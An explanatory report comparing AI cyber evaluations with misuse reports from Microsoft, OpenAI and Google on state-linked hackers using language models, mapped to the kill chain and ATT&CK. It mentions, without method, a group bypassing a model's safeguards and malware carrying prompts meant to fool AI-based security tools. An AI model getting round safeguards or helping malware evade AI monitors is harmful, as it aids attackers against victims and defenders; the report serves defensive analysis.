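# How AI cyber evaluations compare with the observed malicious use of language models

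## Attack phases, techniques and what a coverage gap is

Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and behind coding assistants that run commands on a user's computer. Hackers use them too. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish misuse reports, which describe malicious users the companies have detected on their models or in their threat-intelligence work. Developers, government institutes and academic researchers run cyber evaluations, which test a model's ability to hack or to help a hacker. Comparing the reports with the evaluations can show whether the tests cover the parts of an attack for which real attackers use models.

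Comparing AI cyber evaluations with observed misuse requires a common list of the parts of an attack. Security analysts mostly use two. Staff at the defence company Lockheed Martin devised the kill chain, a model of an intrusion. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour. Both are older than today's language models and were designed for people who defend networks.

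### The kill chain

In *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) took the term "kill chain" from American military doctrine, where it means the series of steps from finding a target to assessing the effect of a strike. They kept the word "chain" because a failure at any step interrupts the whole process. They studied well-resourced groups that return to the same victim for years, and divided these groups' intrusions into seven ordered phases.

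In an invented example, a group of intruders wants the drawings of an unreleased water turbine from the small firm that designed it. The group starts with *reconnaissance*, which means researching and selecting targets. It learns who works on the turbine from the firm's website and the programme of an engineering conference. In the next phase, *weaponization*, the group packs an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and a remote access program into a document that looks like a conference form. *Delivery* means sending this package to the target, here as an email attachment to four engineers.

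One engineer opens the document, and the flaw in her software lets the hidden code run. This is *exploitation*, which in other intrusions may rely on deceiving the user instead of on a software flaw. The code then installs the remote-access program on her computer, which gives the group lasting access (*installation*). The program contacts a server that the group controls, and the intruders can now send her computer instructions from a distance (*command and control*). After these six phases, they reach the seventh, *actions on objectives*. They search for the drawings, find that the firm keeps them on a different machine, move across to it and copy the files out. Hutchins and colleagues would also place corrupting the drawings, or using the engineer's computer only to reach another victim, in this seventh phase.

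The model appeals to defenders because breaking one link is enough to stop an attack. Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three attempts to break into Lockheed Martin by malicious email in March 2009. The third exploited a flaw that the software's maker did not yet know about, so patching could not have stopped it. But the intruders had reused the remote-access program and server from their earlier attempts, and the defenders recognised both.

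The evidence in the same case is uneven across phases. The analysts inferred the reconnaissance from the harmless document that the victim would have seen, which was an exact copy of one on a professional association's website. They had no actions on objectives to record because the intruders never reached that phase.

### Tactics, techniques and sub-techniques

ATT&CK is finer-grained. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* define a *tactic* as the attacker's reason for an action and a *technique* as the way the attacker achieves it. A *sub-technique* is a more specific version of a technique, and a *procedure* is one particular attacker's way of carrying it out. Suppose the intruders at the turbine firm need an employee's password. Their tactic is credential access. Extracting stored passwords from the operating system is a technique, extracting them from one named store is a sub-technique,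 and the specific steps and tools this group uses on this machine are a procedure. Security analysts use "TTPs", short for "tactics, techniques and procedures", to mean any description of how an attacker works.

The part of ATT&CK that matters here is the Enterprise matrix, which covers office networks and cloud services. Version 18, as MITRE's *Updates* (2025) list it, had 14 tactics, 216 techniques and 475 sub-techniques. Most of the tactics already have a place in the turbine case:

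- Before the attack come reconnaissance and resource development, the second of which means making, buying or stealing what the operation needs.
- The email gives the group initial access, the hidden code is execution, and the lasting foothold is persistence.
- Inside the network the intruders may seek higher permissions (privilege escalation), hide from security software (defense evasion), steal passwords (credential access), look around (discovery) and move to other machines (lateral movement).
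- They gather the drawings (collection), direct the compromised machines from outside (command and control) and take the files away (exfiltration). Had they destroyed or altered anything, that would be impact.

The kill chain's seventh phase alone covers several of these tactics, so counts by phase do not convert neatly into counts by tactic. An intruder has to pass through every phase of the kill chain in a fixed order, whereas tactics, as MITRE explains, have no order, and an intrusion may leave some out because the attacker's goals change along the way. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) describes tactics as tags, and a technique carries more than one tag if it serves more than one goal. Anyone who adds up activity by tactic therefore has to decide whether to count a use of such a technique once or under each tactic.

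The categories also change between versions. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April announce version 19, which split defense evasion into stealth, for hiding, and defense impairment, for breaking the tools defenders rely on, bringing the number of tactics to 15. Version 20, described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for October, keeps those 15 tactics and adds techniques that involve AI, for a total of 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. A figure for "defense evasion" under version 18 has no single counterpart in the current matrix, so any comparison has to state which version it uses.

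ATT&CK is a record of what attackers are known to do. MITRE's staff compile it mainly from public incident reports, with some additions from published research on attack methods. Strom and colleagues note that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public. An entry is therefore good evidence that a technique exists, but rather weak evidence of how common it is.

### Who writes misuse reports, and what they can see

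Few organisations hold the records that a misuse report requires. The company that runs a model has the most direct ones, because it can see what a user asked for and what the model returned. If the model was working as an agent (a system that carries out steps itself, for instance by running commands), the company may also see the steps the model took.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes one way to turn such records into a list of techniques, the procedure used at Anthropic. Automated safeguards and human investigators identify accounts that break the company's rules on cyber activity in its chatbot, coding tool and API. Anthropic bans these accounts. Its analysts then extract the TTPs from a summary of each account's activity and match them to ATT&CK entries. They leave out accounts they know too little about to match.

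Security firms and the security teams of large technology companies also see attacks from the victim's side. Google owns one such firm, Mandiant. Its records come from responding to breaches, monitoring networks and studying attackers, according to *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), in which Google DeepMind combined both category systems with misuse records to choose its tests. Investigators can recover the malicious email, the remote-access program and the route through the network, but usually not any conversation in which a model helped write the email or the program.

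Suppose the group that broke into the turbine firm used a chatbot twice, once to compile public information about the engineers and once to polish the English of the email. The chatbot's provider has a record of both requests, either of which might pass for ordinary office work, but it cannot see the break-in. The firm's investigators have evidence of the break-in but no sign of the chatbot. Unless somebody combines the two sets of records, the provider cannot tell whether its model contributed to a theft, and the firm cannot tell that a model was involved.

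Providers have no log of attacks that use a freely downloadable model on the attacker's own machine. When attackers use a commercial service and nobody notices, the provider has a log but doesn't report the activity. The number of accounts can also differ from the number of people, since several people can share an account and one person can open many. A misuse report is therefore best read as a sample of detected use on particular services, with an unknown proportion of other activity missing.

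### Four kinds of cyber evaluation

Rodriguez and colleagues describe the main types of evaluation, and the turbine case can again show how they differ.

A *knowledge benchmark* is a set of questions, often multiple-choice. One might ask which kinds of public information help an intruder select a target. Such questions are easy to write and score for any phase of an attack. However, the answers may have appeared in a model's training data, and knowing about an activity does not mean being able to do it.

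A *capture-the-flag challenge*, or CTF, is a contained hacking exercise that human security specialists also use for practice and competition. The tester gives the model a goal, a description of the environment and some tools, and hides a string of text, the "flag", where only a successful attacker would find it. One challenge might reproduce only the flaw in the engineer's document software. The result is objective because the model either produces the flag or does not. But the setting is simpler than a real attack, often with a single target instead of a whole company network, and Rodriguez and colleagues warn that this may distort estimates of what a model can do.

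In a *cyber range*, the model has to complete several steps in a row on a simulated network. In a range built on the turbine case, it would start from the engineer's computer, find the machine that holds the drawings, reach it and extract them. This tests planning and recovery from mistakes, which a short exercise can miss.

*Uplift studies* measure what a model adds to an attacker's ability, speed or scale. The obvious design is to give similar tasks to people with and without a model and compare how they do. The result can matter even when the model could not complete the task alone. Rodriguez and colleagues distinguish *capability uplift*, which lets more people mount sophisticated attacks, from *throughput uplift*, which lets attackers work faster or against more targets. The turbine group would gain mainly throughput uplift, because it could already write a passable email.

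(Rodriguez and colleagues also list forecasting studies, which predict effects on the cost or frequency of attacks. These are estimates about the world and do not score a model on a task, so they add nothing to a count of what evaluations test.)

### From two columns to a gap

A common list of phases makes it simple to compare how much attackers use models in each phase with how much evaluations test that phase. A phase has a coverage gap when attackers use models heavily in it but evaluations test it little.

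The idea of a coverage gap has a precedent in network defence. Strom and colleagues describe a "defensive gap assessment", in which an organisation goes through ATT&CK looking for behaviour it could neither detect nor stop. They caution against treating ATT&CK as a checklist, because a technique may have many procedures, some not yet known, and detecting one does not cover the technique. Similarly, a model's score on one password-theft exercise is weak evidence about password theft in general. Someone has to decide how many tests, and how varied, count as coverage.

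In a cyber range, a model may have to explore the simulated network before it can find the drawings. If the testers record only whether it found them, they don't learn how well it explores. Evaluation coverage here therefore includes only the phases or techniques on which a set of tests *scores* a model, not every phase the model passes through.

The column for use hides a larger ambiguity, because "high use" can mean many users, many actions or much harm. The following figures are invented, and cover four of the seven phases:

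| Phase | Accounts using a model (of 100) | Actions on record | Harm in the cases seen | Tests that score the phase (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 60 | 300 | Low | 2 |
| Exploitation | 45 | 500 | Medium | 30 |
| Installation | 8 | 2,000 | Medium | 3 |
| Actions on objectives | 4 | 90 | High | 2 |

The clearest gap in this table is delivery if we measure by accounts, installation if we measure by actions, and actions on objectives if we measure by harm. A handful of users, perhaps with automated agents, generate most of the recorded activity in installation. Hardly anyone in the table attempts actions on objectives with a model's help. Exploitation is well tested by all three measures. None of the measures is wrong, but test designers would prioritize different phases depending on which one they used.

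Guru and colleagues count accounts and observed actions separately, and give each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that combines the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. Because potential impact counts, an account can score highly for working malware that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has deployed. A high score can therefore reflect either damage done or damage that an analyst thinks possible.

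A phase also counts as a coverage gap if few evaluations test it and attackers could gain a great deal from using models in it, even if they make little use of them today. They might gain a lot, for example, because the phase is slow and needs rare skills. The evidence for such a gap is a judgement about what models could change rather than a record of what attackers have done. A low entry in the use column is not enough to establish whether a phase is a gap, since it may mean that attackers do not use models in that phase or only that no provider could see them do it.

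## Microsoft and OpenAI's categories of language-model use by hackers

OpenAI first reported publicly on malicious users on 14 February 2024, in a joint publication with Microsoft. Microsoft was tracking more than 300 threat actors, 160 of them linked to states, and knew some of the infrastructure they used. OpenAI could see what users asked its models. Microsoft shared information about activity from known attackers' infrastructure with OpenAI, which terminated the accounts of five state-linked groups.

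Microsoft sorted the groups' requests into "LLM-themed" tactics, techniques and procedures (LLM stands for large language model). OpenAI adopted these categories and was still using them for hacking cases in October 2025. They are therefore an obvious way to classify observed use when comparing it with evaluations.

### What five state-linked groups asked for

In Microsoft's naming system, the second word of a group's name indicates its country: Blizzard for Russia, Sleet for North Korea, Sandstorm for Iran and Typhoon for China.

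Forest Blizzard, a hacking group within Russian military intelligence, asked language models about satellite communication protocols and radar imaging, possibly in connection with the war in Ukraine. It also asked for help with simple scripts for handling files and data. Microsoft labelled the questions "LLM-informed reconnaissance" and the scripting requests "LLM-enhanced scripting techniques".

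Emerald Sleet collects intelligence from experts on North Korea, often by posing as an academic institution or a non-governmental organisation. It asked models to identify such experts and their organisations (reconnaissance) and to draft text, probably for deceptive emails (LLM-supported social engineering). It also asked for explanations of publicly known software flaws (LLM-assisted vulnerability research) and help with basic scripts.

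Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft connects to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, used models to write phishing emails. In one, the group posed as an international development agency, and in another it tried to draw prominent feminists to a website it had built. Besides this social engineering, the group requested scripts for apps, websites and communication with remote servers. It also sought help with hiding on a compromised machine, which Microsoft called "LLM-enhanced anomaly detection evasion".

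Charcoal Typhoon, a Chinese group, researched technologies and vulnerabilities, worked on scripts, and translated messages, probably to approach or manipulate targets. Microsoft classed these uses as reconnaissance, scripting and social engineering. The group also asked about advanced commands and deeper access to a system, which Microsoft considered typical of an intruder already inside and labelled "LLM-refined operational command techniques".

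The other Chinese group, Salmon Typhoon, used models much like a search engine, asking about intelligence agencies, notable people and other hackers (reconnaissance). It also used them to find coding errors (scripting), but a model refused its request for code with an apparently malicious purpose. Microsoft classed the group's interest in particular file types and in concealment as operational command techniques, and its translation of technical papers as "LLM-aided technical translation and explanation".

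Microsoft and OpenAI had seen no significant attack that used the models they monitor closely, and no particularly novel way of attacking with AI. This finding covers only the monitored models, and Microsoft does not define "significant". OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) relates the five cases to earlier tests with outside security experts. In those tests GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave only limited, incremental help with malicious tasks beyond what public tools without AI offered.

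### Eleven labels, nine of them defined

Microsoft's post defines nine categories in an appendix. Two more, listed last in the table below, appear only in its profiles of the Chinese groups.

| Category | What the model helps with | Groups given the label |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-informed reconnaissance | Gathering useful information about technologies and possible weaknesses | Forest Blizzard, Emerald Sleet, Charcoal Typhoon, Salmon Typhoon |
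| LLM-enhanced scripting techniques | Writing or improving short programs, including quite ordinary ones | All five |
| LLM-supported social engineering | Translating and composing messages that win over or deceive people | Emerald Sleet, Crimson Sandstorm, Charcoal Typhoon |
| LLM-assisted vulnerability research | Understanding and finding flaws in software and systems | Emerald Sleet |
| LLM-enhanced anomaly detection evasion | Making malicious activity blend in with normal activity | Crimson Sandstorm |
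| LLM-aided development | Building tools and programs, including malware | None |
| LLM-optimized payload crafting | Creating and refining the code that an attack delivers | None |
| LLM-directed security feature bypass | Getting past protections such as two-factor authentication | None |
| LLM-advised resource development | Making or modifying tools, and planning operations | None |
| LLM-refined operational command techniques | Controlling a system after breaking in | Charcoal Typhoon, Salmon Typhoon |
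| LLM-aided technical translation and explanation | Translating computing terms and technical papers | Salmon Typhoon |

Microsoft names no group for four of the nine categories it defines. It based the appendix on the five cases and on "other potential misuse of AI", so the list mixes observed uses with anticipated ones. Treating all nine as behaviour observed in early 2024 would overstate what the companies had found.

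Microsoft also proposed adding the categories to MITRE's catalogues, and was working with MITRE to bring them into ATT&CK or into ATLAS, a MITRE knowledge base on threats to AI systems. OpenAI later headed its tables "LLM ATT&CK Framework Category", which refers to Microsoft's proposal, though a reader could easily mistake it for a part of ATT&CK itself. MITRE has since added techniques that involve AI to ATT&CK, some of them in version 20. Microsoft's categories fit ATT&CK awkwardly because an ATT&CK technique is something an attacker does, whereas most of the categories record that a model helped with it. For example, sending a phishing email is the same technique whether a person or a chatbot wrote the text.

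### How OpenAI applied the categories

The most fully documented example is SweetSpecter, a group that OpenAI suspects is based in China. In May 2024, an outside source told OpenAI that the group was posing as a ChatGPT user who needed support and emailing malicious attachments to OpenAI employees. Security systems blocked the emails. OpenAI then examined the infrastructure behind the campaign and found that a cluster of ChatGPT accounts was also using it.

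OpenAI was the provider and the intended victim at once, so it could connect an attempted break-in with the attackers' requests to a model. (It does not claim that its models wrote those particular emails.) OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), the company's report for October of that year, gives twelve examples of the requests and assigns each to one of Microsoft's categories:

| What the SweetSpecter accounts asked about | Category |
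|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in various applications | LLM-informed reconnaissance |
| Finding versions of a common software component that have a well-known critical flaw | LLM-informed reconnaissance |
| Content management systems popular abroad | LLM-informed reconnaissance |
| Particular flaws, by catalogue number | LLM-informed reconnaissance |
| How internet-wide scanners are made | LLM-informed reconnaissance |
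| Using a public testing tool to place a backdoor on a server | LLM-assisted vulnerability research |
| Exploiting the infrastructure of a prominent carmaker | LLM-assisted vulnerability research |
| Code for sending text messages automatically | LLM-enhanced scripting techniques |
| Debugging an extension for a cybersecurity tool | LLM-enhanced scripting techniques |
| Debugging part of a larger system for sending text messages | LLM-aided development |
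| Themes that would interest government employees, and names for attachments | LLM-supported social engineering |
| Variations on a job recruitment message | LLM-supported social engineering |

Some of the categories are hard to tell apart. OpenAI labelled one request about code for sending text messages as scripting and another as development. It counted questions about specific catalogued flaws as reconnaissance, whereas Microsoft had classified Emerald Sleet's interest in one such flaw as vulnerability research. OpenAI's one-line summary of the case also mentions anomaly detection evasion, but none of the twelve examples has that label, so the examples evidently omit some of what the accounts did.

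OpenAI made similar tables for two Iranian actors. One is CyberAv3ngers, a group known for attacks on water systems in Pennsylvania and Ireland. Six of the 17 rows in its table are reconnaissance, including questions about default passwords for industrial equipment. Another four are labeled "LLM-assisted post compromise activity", a category that is not in Microsoft's post. OpenAI used it for questions about obtaining passwords from a computer.

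The other actor, STORM-0817, was developing Android spyware and a tool for collecting data from Instagram profiles. The group seems to have tried the tool on a journalist critical of the Iranian government. OpenAI could see this work before the spyware was fully operational, while an investigator starting from a victim's machine could not have.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) applied the categories to activity further from hacking, in which people with invented careers applied for remote IT jobs in a pattern that resembled known North Korean schemes. OpenAI classified their résumés and interview answers as social engineering, advice on disguising the location of a company laptop as anomaly detection evasion, and a program for keeping a computer awake as development. The report also covered hacking cases, including ScopeCreep, in which Russian-speaking users worked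 on Windows malware and the infrastructure to control it (Cybersecurity Help, *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors*).

The October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* has three hacking cases. OpenAI gave four tags to a malware developer with apparent links to Russian-speaking criminals: payload crafting, anomaly detection evasion, post-compromise activity and the newly coined "LLM guided infrastructure profiling". The last tag covers building and refining command-and-control infrastructure, which makes the name odd, since "profiling" suggests studying somebody else's systems.

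OpenAI also applied category labels, including payload crafting, to Chinese-language users who wrote phishing emails and worked on malware. For a group of Korean-language accounts, it listed areas of work, such as credential theft and phishing, instead of using categories. By then there were thirteen labels, eleven from Microsoft and two from OpenAI, and OpenAI had not published definitions of its two alongside the cases.

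These seem to be the latest hacking cases that OpenAI has tagged in this way. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), covers two scams, four influence operations and one case of "virtual targeting", in which users probably based in China looked up information about Americans and drafted emails that resembled social engineering. OpenAI describes the scams using its own categories of "ping" (making contact), "zing" (stirring emotion) and "sting" (extracting money). One of the influence cases is called "cyber special operations", but it concerns efforts to silence critics of the Chinese government, not network intrusions.

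Later reports have even less to do with hacking. OpenAI's June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers two campaigns of social media posts. Its August report, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), covers accounts that promoted a fake think tank. The 8 October report covers two more influence operations, one Russian and one Iranian, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

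Hackers may still be using ChatGPT, since a company chooses which cases to publish and may change the subjects of its reports even if the activity on its service stays the same. But because of the change, the tagged series has nothing to compare with evaluations of 2026 models.

### New capability or faster work

In October 2024, OpenAI found that its models gave the hacking group SweetSpecter no capability that it could not have obtained from public sources. OpenAI had also seen no meaningful breakthrough in creating substantially new malware across all the operations it had disrupted that year. A year later, it again found no new tactics and no novel offensive capability.

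The requests make this plausible. Much of what CyberAv3ngers asked for was information that attackers used to get from a search engine. The Chinese-language users of October 2025 discussed details of encryption with ChatGPT but then protected their traffic with a simple, unchanging key. OpenAI also reports that its models refused clearly malicious requests. Many of the other requests fell into what it calls a "gray zone" of questions that an ordinary programmer could also ask.

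OpenAI found no evidence of what Rodriguez and colleagues call capability uplift, but its description of the Chinese-language users points to throughput uplift. These users wanted incremental efficiency in work they already did, and they valued speed and emails adapted to local norms. Although the same help exists elsewhere, it is unclear how long an attacker would have needed to find it or how many more targets the attacker can now approach. OpenAI does not estimate the time saved.

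OpenAI also has limited knowledge of what users do outside the chat. It could not independently verify any of the Russian-speaking developer's activity outside its platform, and it declined to judge whether the fake job applicants succeeded because that would have required information from several other parties. OpenAI is assessing its own product, and outsiders can check only the examples it publishes. The conclusion dates from October 2025 at the latest, so it does not cover the newer models that OpenAI has since tested for hacking ability.

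### Microsoft's stages of an attack in 2026

Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) goes through an attack stage by stage and does not use the LLM-themed labels. Its headings resemble ATT&CK's tactics and include 11 of the 14 in version 18. The missing three are execution, credential access, and command and control, although Microsoft discusses command-and-control servers under resource development.

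Microsoft reports that most malicious use still consists of producing text, code or media, while people choose the objectives and targets and decide when to deploy an attack. Microsoft's best-documented examples are North Korean schemes to place IT workers in foreign companies. Workers whom Microsoft tracks as Jasper Sleet used AI to extract the required skills from job advertisements, invent suitable identities and insert their faces into stolen identity documents. Once hired, they used it to answer colleagues' emails and keep up with their technical work.

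Microsoft places the study of job advertisements under reconnaissance, the false identities under social engineering and initial access, and the daily office work under "operational persistence and defense evasion". OpenAI had put most of a very similar employment scheme under one heading, social engineering. Microsoft's categories make it clearer at which stages the language model helped. They also show how poorly the employment scheme fits the kill chain, because an employee with a company laptop has access without having delivered or exploited anything.

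A second North Korean group, Coral Sleet, comes closer to conventional hacking. It used AI coding tools to generate, refine and rewrite malware components, and Microsoft attributes rapid growth in the group's capability to this practice. Coral Sleet also used agentic tools in what Microsoft calls a "fully AI-enabled workflow" for developing lures. The workflow included building websites for fake companies, setting up remote infrastructure, and testing and deploying malicious code. The group bypassed a model's safeguards to create some of that code.

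"Fully AI-enabled" need not mean autonomous. Microsoft does not report how many of the steps ran without a person's decision, and elsewhere in its account it describes malware development as guided by people from start to finish. It had not yet seen attackers use agents on a large scale, which it attributed mainly to unreliability and operational constraints. The Coral Sleet case is therefore evidence that one group had used AI to link several preparatory steps by early 2026, but not that this was common or that AI ran the break-in that followed.

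Part of the evidence on Coral Sleet comes from the malware's code, where Microsoft found conversational comments and emoji used as status markers, both typical of AI coding tools. Such traces let an investigator suspect that a model was involved without records from its provider. But they are weak evidence, and attackers can remove them. In October 2025, OpenAI described a scam network that seems to have removed em dashes from its messages after people began to treat them as a sign of AI writing.

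For the later stages of an attack, Microsoft describes attackers who use AI to make sense of an unfamiliar network, choose the next machine, work out how to gain higher permissions, pick out valuable files and set a ransom. Other misuse reports cover these stages least, so the descriptions would be valuable for finding coverage gaps. But Microsoft names no group or incident under any of its seven post-compromise headings, from discovery to impact, so readers cannot tell whether its description of a given use is based on many intrusions or one.

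### From labels to phases, and from examples to numbers

Most of the 2024 labels describe a kind of help, and the same kind of help can serve several phases of an attack. The scripts that Crimson Sandstorm requested would, among other things, collect data from websites, run tasks when a user signs in and send information out of a system by email. An analyst could plausibly assign these to reconnaissance, persistence and exfiltration, but all three are labelled "scripting". A list that gives only that label has no entry to compare with a model's score on an exfiltration evaluation.

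The labelling of command-and-control infrastructure is a worse problem, because it varies from case to case. OpenAI called work on it "development" for STORM-0817, "infrastructure profiling" for the Russian-speaking developer and "payload crafting" for the Chinese-language users. In 2026 Microsoft put it under resource development. Anyone looking for this activity by label would have to search four categories, each of which also contains other things. The short descriptions of what users asked for are therefore a better basis for comparison than the labels, though sorting them by phase takes more work and some judgement.

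OpenAI reported that it most often saw its models used in an intermediate phase, after attackers had basic tools such as email accounts and before they released finished malware or posts. This phase corresponds roughly to weaponization and the preparation of delivery in the kill chain. Models may help attackers most in this phase, but it is also the phase a chatbot provider can observe best, because drafting and debugging happen in the chat and the attack itself happens elsewhere.

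The tables also don't show how often hackers use language models for each purpose. The three hacking cases of October 2024 have 32 rows between them, of which twelve are reconnaissance, five each scripting and vulnerability research, four post-compromise activity, and two each development, social engineering and anomaly detection evasion. Reconnaissance's share of the rows, more than a third, may not match its share of hackers' use, because the rows are examples and differ enormously in size. Two questions about default passwords take up two rows for CyberAv3ngers, while STORM-0817's spyware and the server that controls it share one.

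The way the actors were chosen further distorts the totals. Microsoft picked its five groups in 2024 because they best represented the techniques it wanted the industry to track, and it found them by starting from attackers it already knew. All three hacking cases of October 2024 began with a tip. All five of Microsoft's groups asked for help with scripts, so such requests were not limited to one country's hackers, but this sample can't be used to estimate how common they are among hackers in general.

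Adding up cases across the two companies' reports would also be a mistake, because the reports are not independent. In its 2026 account of reconnaissance, Microsoft cites Emerald Sleet's research into a known software flaw, an example it had published in 2024 under vulnerability research. Microsoft's description of how attackers build covert infrastructure also matches, almost word for word, OpenAI's table entry for the Russian-speaking developer of October 2025. Microsoft was probably drawing on that case, so a combined tally would count the developer twice.

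## Google's reports on the misuse of Gemini, January 2025 to November 2026

Google's threat analysts were already tracking state-backed hackers across the company's other services when they began publishing on the misuse of Gemini, Google's AI assistant. Mandiant also gave them records from break-ins. Their first report sorted hackers' requests by the seven phases of the kill chain, which are easier to compare with a list of evaluations than Microsoft's and OpenAI's labels.

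*Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, which Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) published in January 2025, covers government-backed users of Gemini's web application. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget that the research took place during 2024. GTIG has since widened its reports to include criminals, malware and models that Google does not run.

### Gemini requests by country and phase

GTIG started with attackers it already knew. It tracks state-backed groups and their infrastructure through technical signals, and it matched those signals with activity on Google's platforms. Analysts, helped by a language model, then reviewed the prompts these groups had sent to Gemini. A group that GTIG did not track, or that hid its connection to known infrastructure, was unlikely to appear in the results.

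GTIG found hacking groups from more than 20 countries using Gemini and profiled the groups from four of those countries. More than ten Iranian groups used Gemini, and together they were the heaviest users. One of them, APT42, accounted for over 30% of the Iranian groups' use. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a common label for government-backed hackers.) GTIG also counted more than 20 Chinese groups, nine North Korean and three Russian.

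The groups' requests differed by country. Iranian groups researched defence organisations and publicly known software flaws, and wrote phishing material. Chinese groups often asked questions that an IT administrator might ask, but that could help an intruder move deeper into a network. North Korean groups worked on malware, researched companies and drafted cover letters, probably for the kind of fraudulent remote employment that Microsoft and OpenAI describe. The few Russian requests mostly concerned code.

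A chart in the report places 32 topics under the phases of the kill chain:

| Phase | Topics listed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 8 | Defence experts, the US military, targets' domain names |
| Weaponization | 4 | Rewriting public malware in another programming language, adding encryption to code |
| Delivery | 3 | Phishing techniques, text aimed at a US defence organisation |
| Exploitation | 4 | Publicly reported flaws, including flaws in internet-connected devices |
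| Installation | 4 | Putting an email plug-in on every computer without users noticing |
| Command and control | 5 | Reading a computer's logs remotely, finding administrators' machines |
| Actions on objectives | 4 | Extracting emails, uploading large files to cloud storage |

Thirteen of the 32 topics fall in the last three phases, which come after the attacker has broken in. A chatbot provider can evidently see some of this activity when intruders ask for technical help. But a topic, like a row in OpenAI's tables, may represent one prompt or hundreds.

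Some of GTIG's sorting is also debatable. Finding administrators' machines, for instance, is closer to ATT&CK's discovery tactic than to command and control. GTIG's chart lists a request about getting into a mail server with stolen credentials under exploitation, while its profile of China lists the same request under reconnaissance. Using the kill chain avoids vague labels, but analysts still have to decide where each request belongs.

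### Whether the hackers gained new capability

The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) concluded that generative AI let attackers work faster and at higher volume, but it saw no sign that they were developing novel capabilities. It compared the models with Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two toolkits for attacking computer systems. GTIG said the models give skilled groups a useful framework and help less skilled ones learn and build tools more quickly. Gemini helped with common tasks such as summarizing, explaining and simple coding, and generally refused more elaborate or openly malicious requests.

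"Novel" is a demanding standard, because a capability that is new to one group may already be common among others. A weak group that becomes able to write its own malware has gained what Rodriguez and colleagues call capability uplift, even if stronger groups have written similar malware for years. GTIG's finding does not rule out such gains.

The next report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025), contains a possible example. GTIG reports that the Iranian group TEMP.Zagros used Gemini for research while moving from public tools to its own malware. GTIG calls the move an evolution in the group's capability, but it is unclear whether the group could have made it without Gemini. The group also gave Gemini a script containing the address of its control server and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt the campaign.

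Russian groups used Gemini little in the January figures, and GTIG did not know why. They might have been avoiding Western services that could monitor them, running models on their own machines, or using Russian products or Gemini's Western competitors. They could therefore have been using AI heavily despite their low use of Gemini, and by June 2025 GTIG had found a Russian group using a different model in an attack.

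### Malware that calls a model while it runs

Most of the requests in earlier misuse reports came from a person sitting at a chatbot. In the November 2025 report, GTIG described malware that itself sends requests to a model after reaching a victim's computer. It listed five malware families with what it considered novel AI features:

| Malware | Purpose | Role of AI | Status in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
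| PROMPTSTEAL | Collects documents and system information | A model writes the commands that collect them | Used in operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Steals software developers' credentials | AI tools already on the victim's computer look for more secrets | Used in operations |
| FRUITSHELL | Gives an attacker remote control | Built-in prompts are meant to get past AI-based security tools | Used in operations |
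| PROMPTFLUX | Installs other software | Gemini rewrites the malware to hide it from antivirus programs | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Encrypts files for ransom | A model writes scripts to search, copy and encrypt files | Experimental |

The Russian group was APT28, which Microsoft calls Forest Blizzard. Its use of PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine was the first time GTIG had seen malware query a language model in a live operation. The malware queried a version of Qwen, an openly available Chinese model, through the hosting platform Hugging Face. Google's record of Gemini prompts would not have revealed any of this. GTIG learned how the malware worked by examining it.

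PROMPTSTEAL uses AI in the final phase of the kill chain, for which misuse reports contain few well-documented cases. But the model's task is easy, because it only turns a fixed request into short commands that a competent programmer could have written in advance. The malware runs these commands without checking them. Using a model may mainly help the attacker avoid detection, since the malware doesn't contain the commands for security software to find. A high score on a difficult hacking test is a poor indicator of whether a model can do this task, because much weaker models can do it too.

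PROMPTFLUX attracted attention because it was designed to rewrite itself, but its developer had disabled the function that would have updated the malware. GTIG judged that the version it examined could not compromise a network or device. GTIG uses the phrase "novel AI capabilities" for both this unfinished program and the malware APT28 used against Ukraine, so the status column matters more than the number of families.

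The same report describes people using Gemini in every phase of an attack. One suspected Chinese group used it for reconnaissance, phishing, movement between machines, command and control, and data theft. The group also asked Gemini about unfamiliar cloud systems, and appeared to have working credentials for one of them. A North Korean group used Gemini to research where cryptocurrency wallets store their data and to write messages to deceive the wallets' owners.

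GTIG also studied advertisements for AI tools on criminal forums and found that sellers promoted almost every notable product as helping with phishing. The advertisements are evidence of what criminals wanted to buy, or at least of what sellers thought they wanted, but they do not show that the tools worked.

### From a Gemini search to a phishing campaign

The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* covers the last quarter of 2025. Its most useful addition is that it connects some requests to Gemini with attacks outside it.

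The group UNC6418 used Gemini to look for account credentials and email addresses. Shortly afterwards, GTIG saw the group target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign that focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. Google therefore had evidence of both the Gemini use and the attack, whereas in the invented turbine case that evidence was split between the chatbot provider and the firm's investigators. The link between Gemini use and attack is weaker for TEMP.Hex, a Chinese group that researched individuals in Pakistan and later attacked similar targets there.

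The UNC6418 case shows that the group's research with Gemini supported a real operation, which most earlier examples of AI-assisted reconnaissance could not show. But even this case doesn't show how much Gemini helped. The group might have found the same addresses with a search engine, and GTIG does not estimate how long that would have taken.

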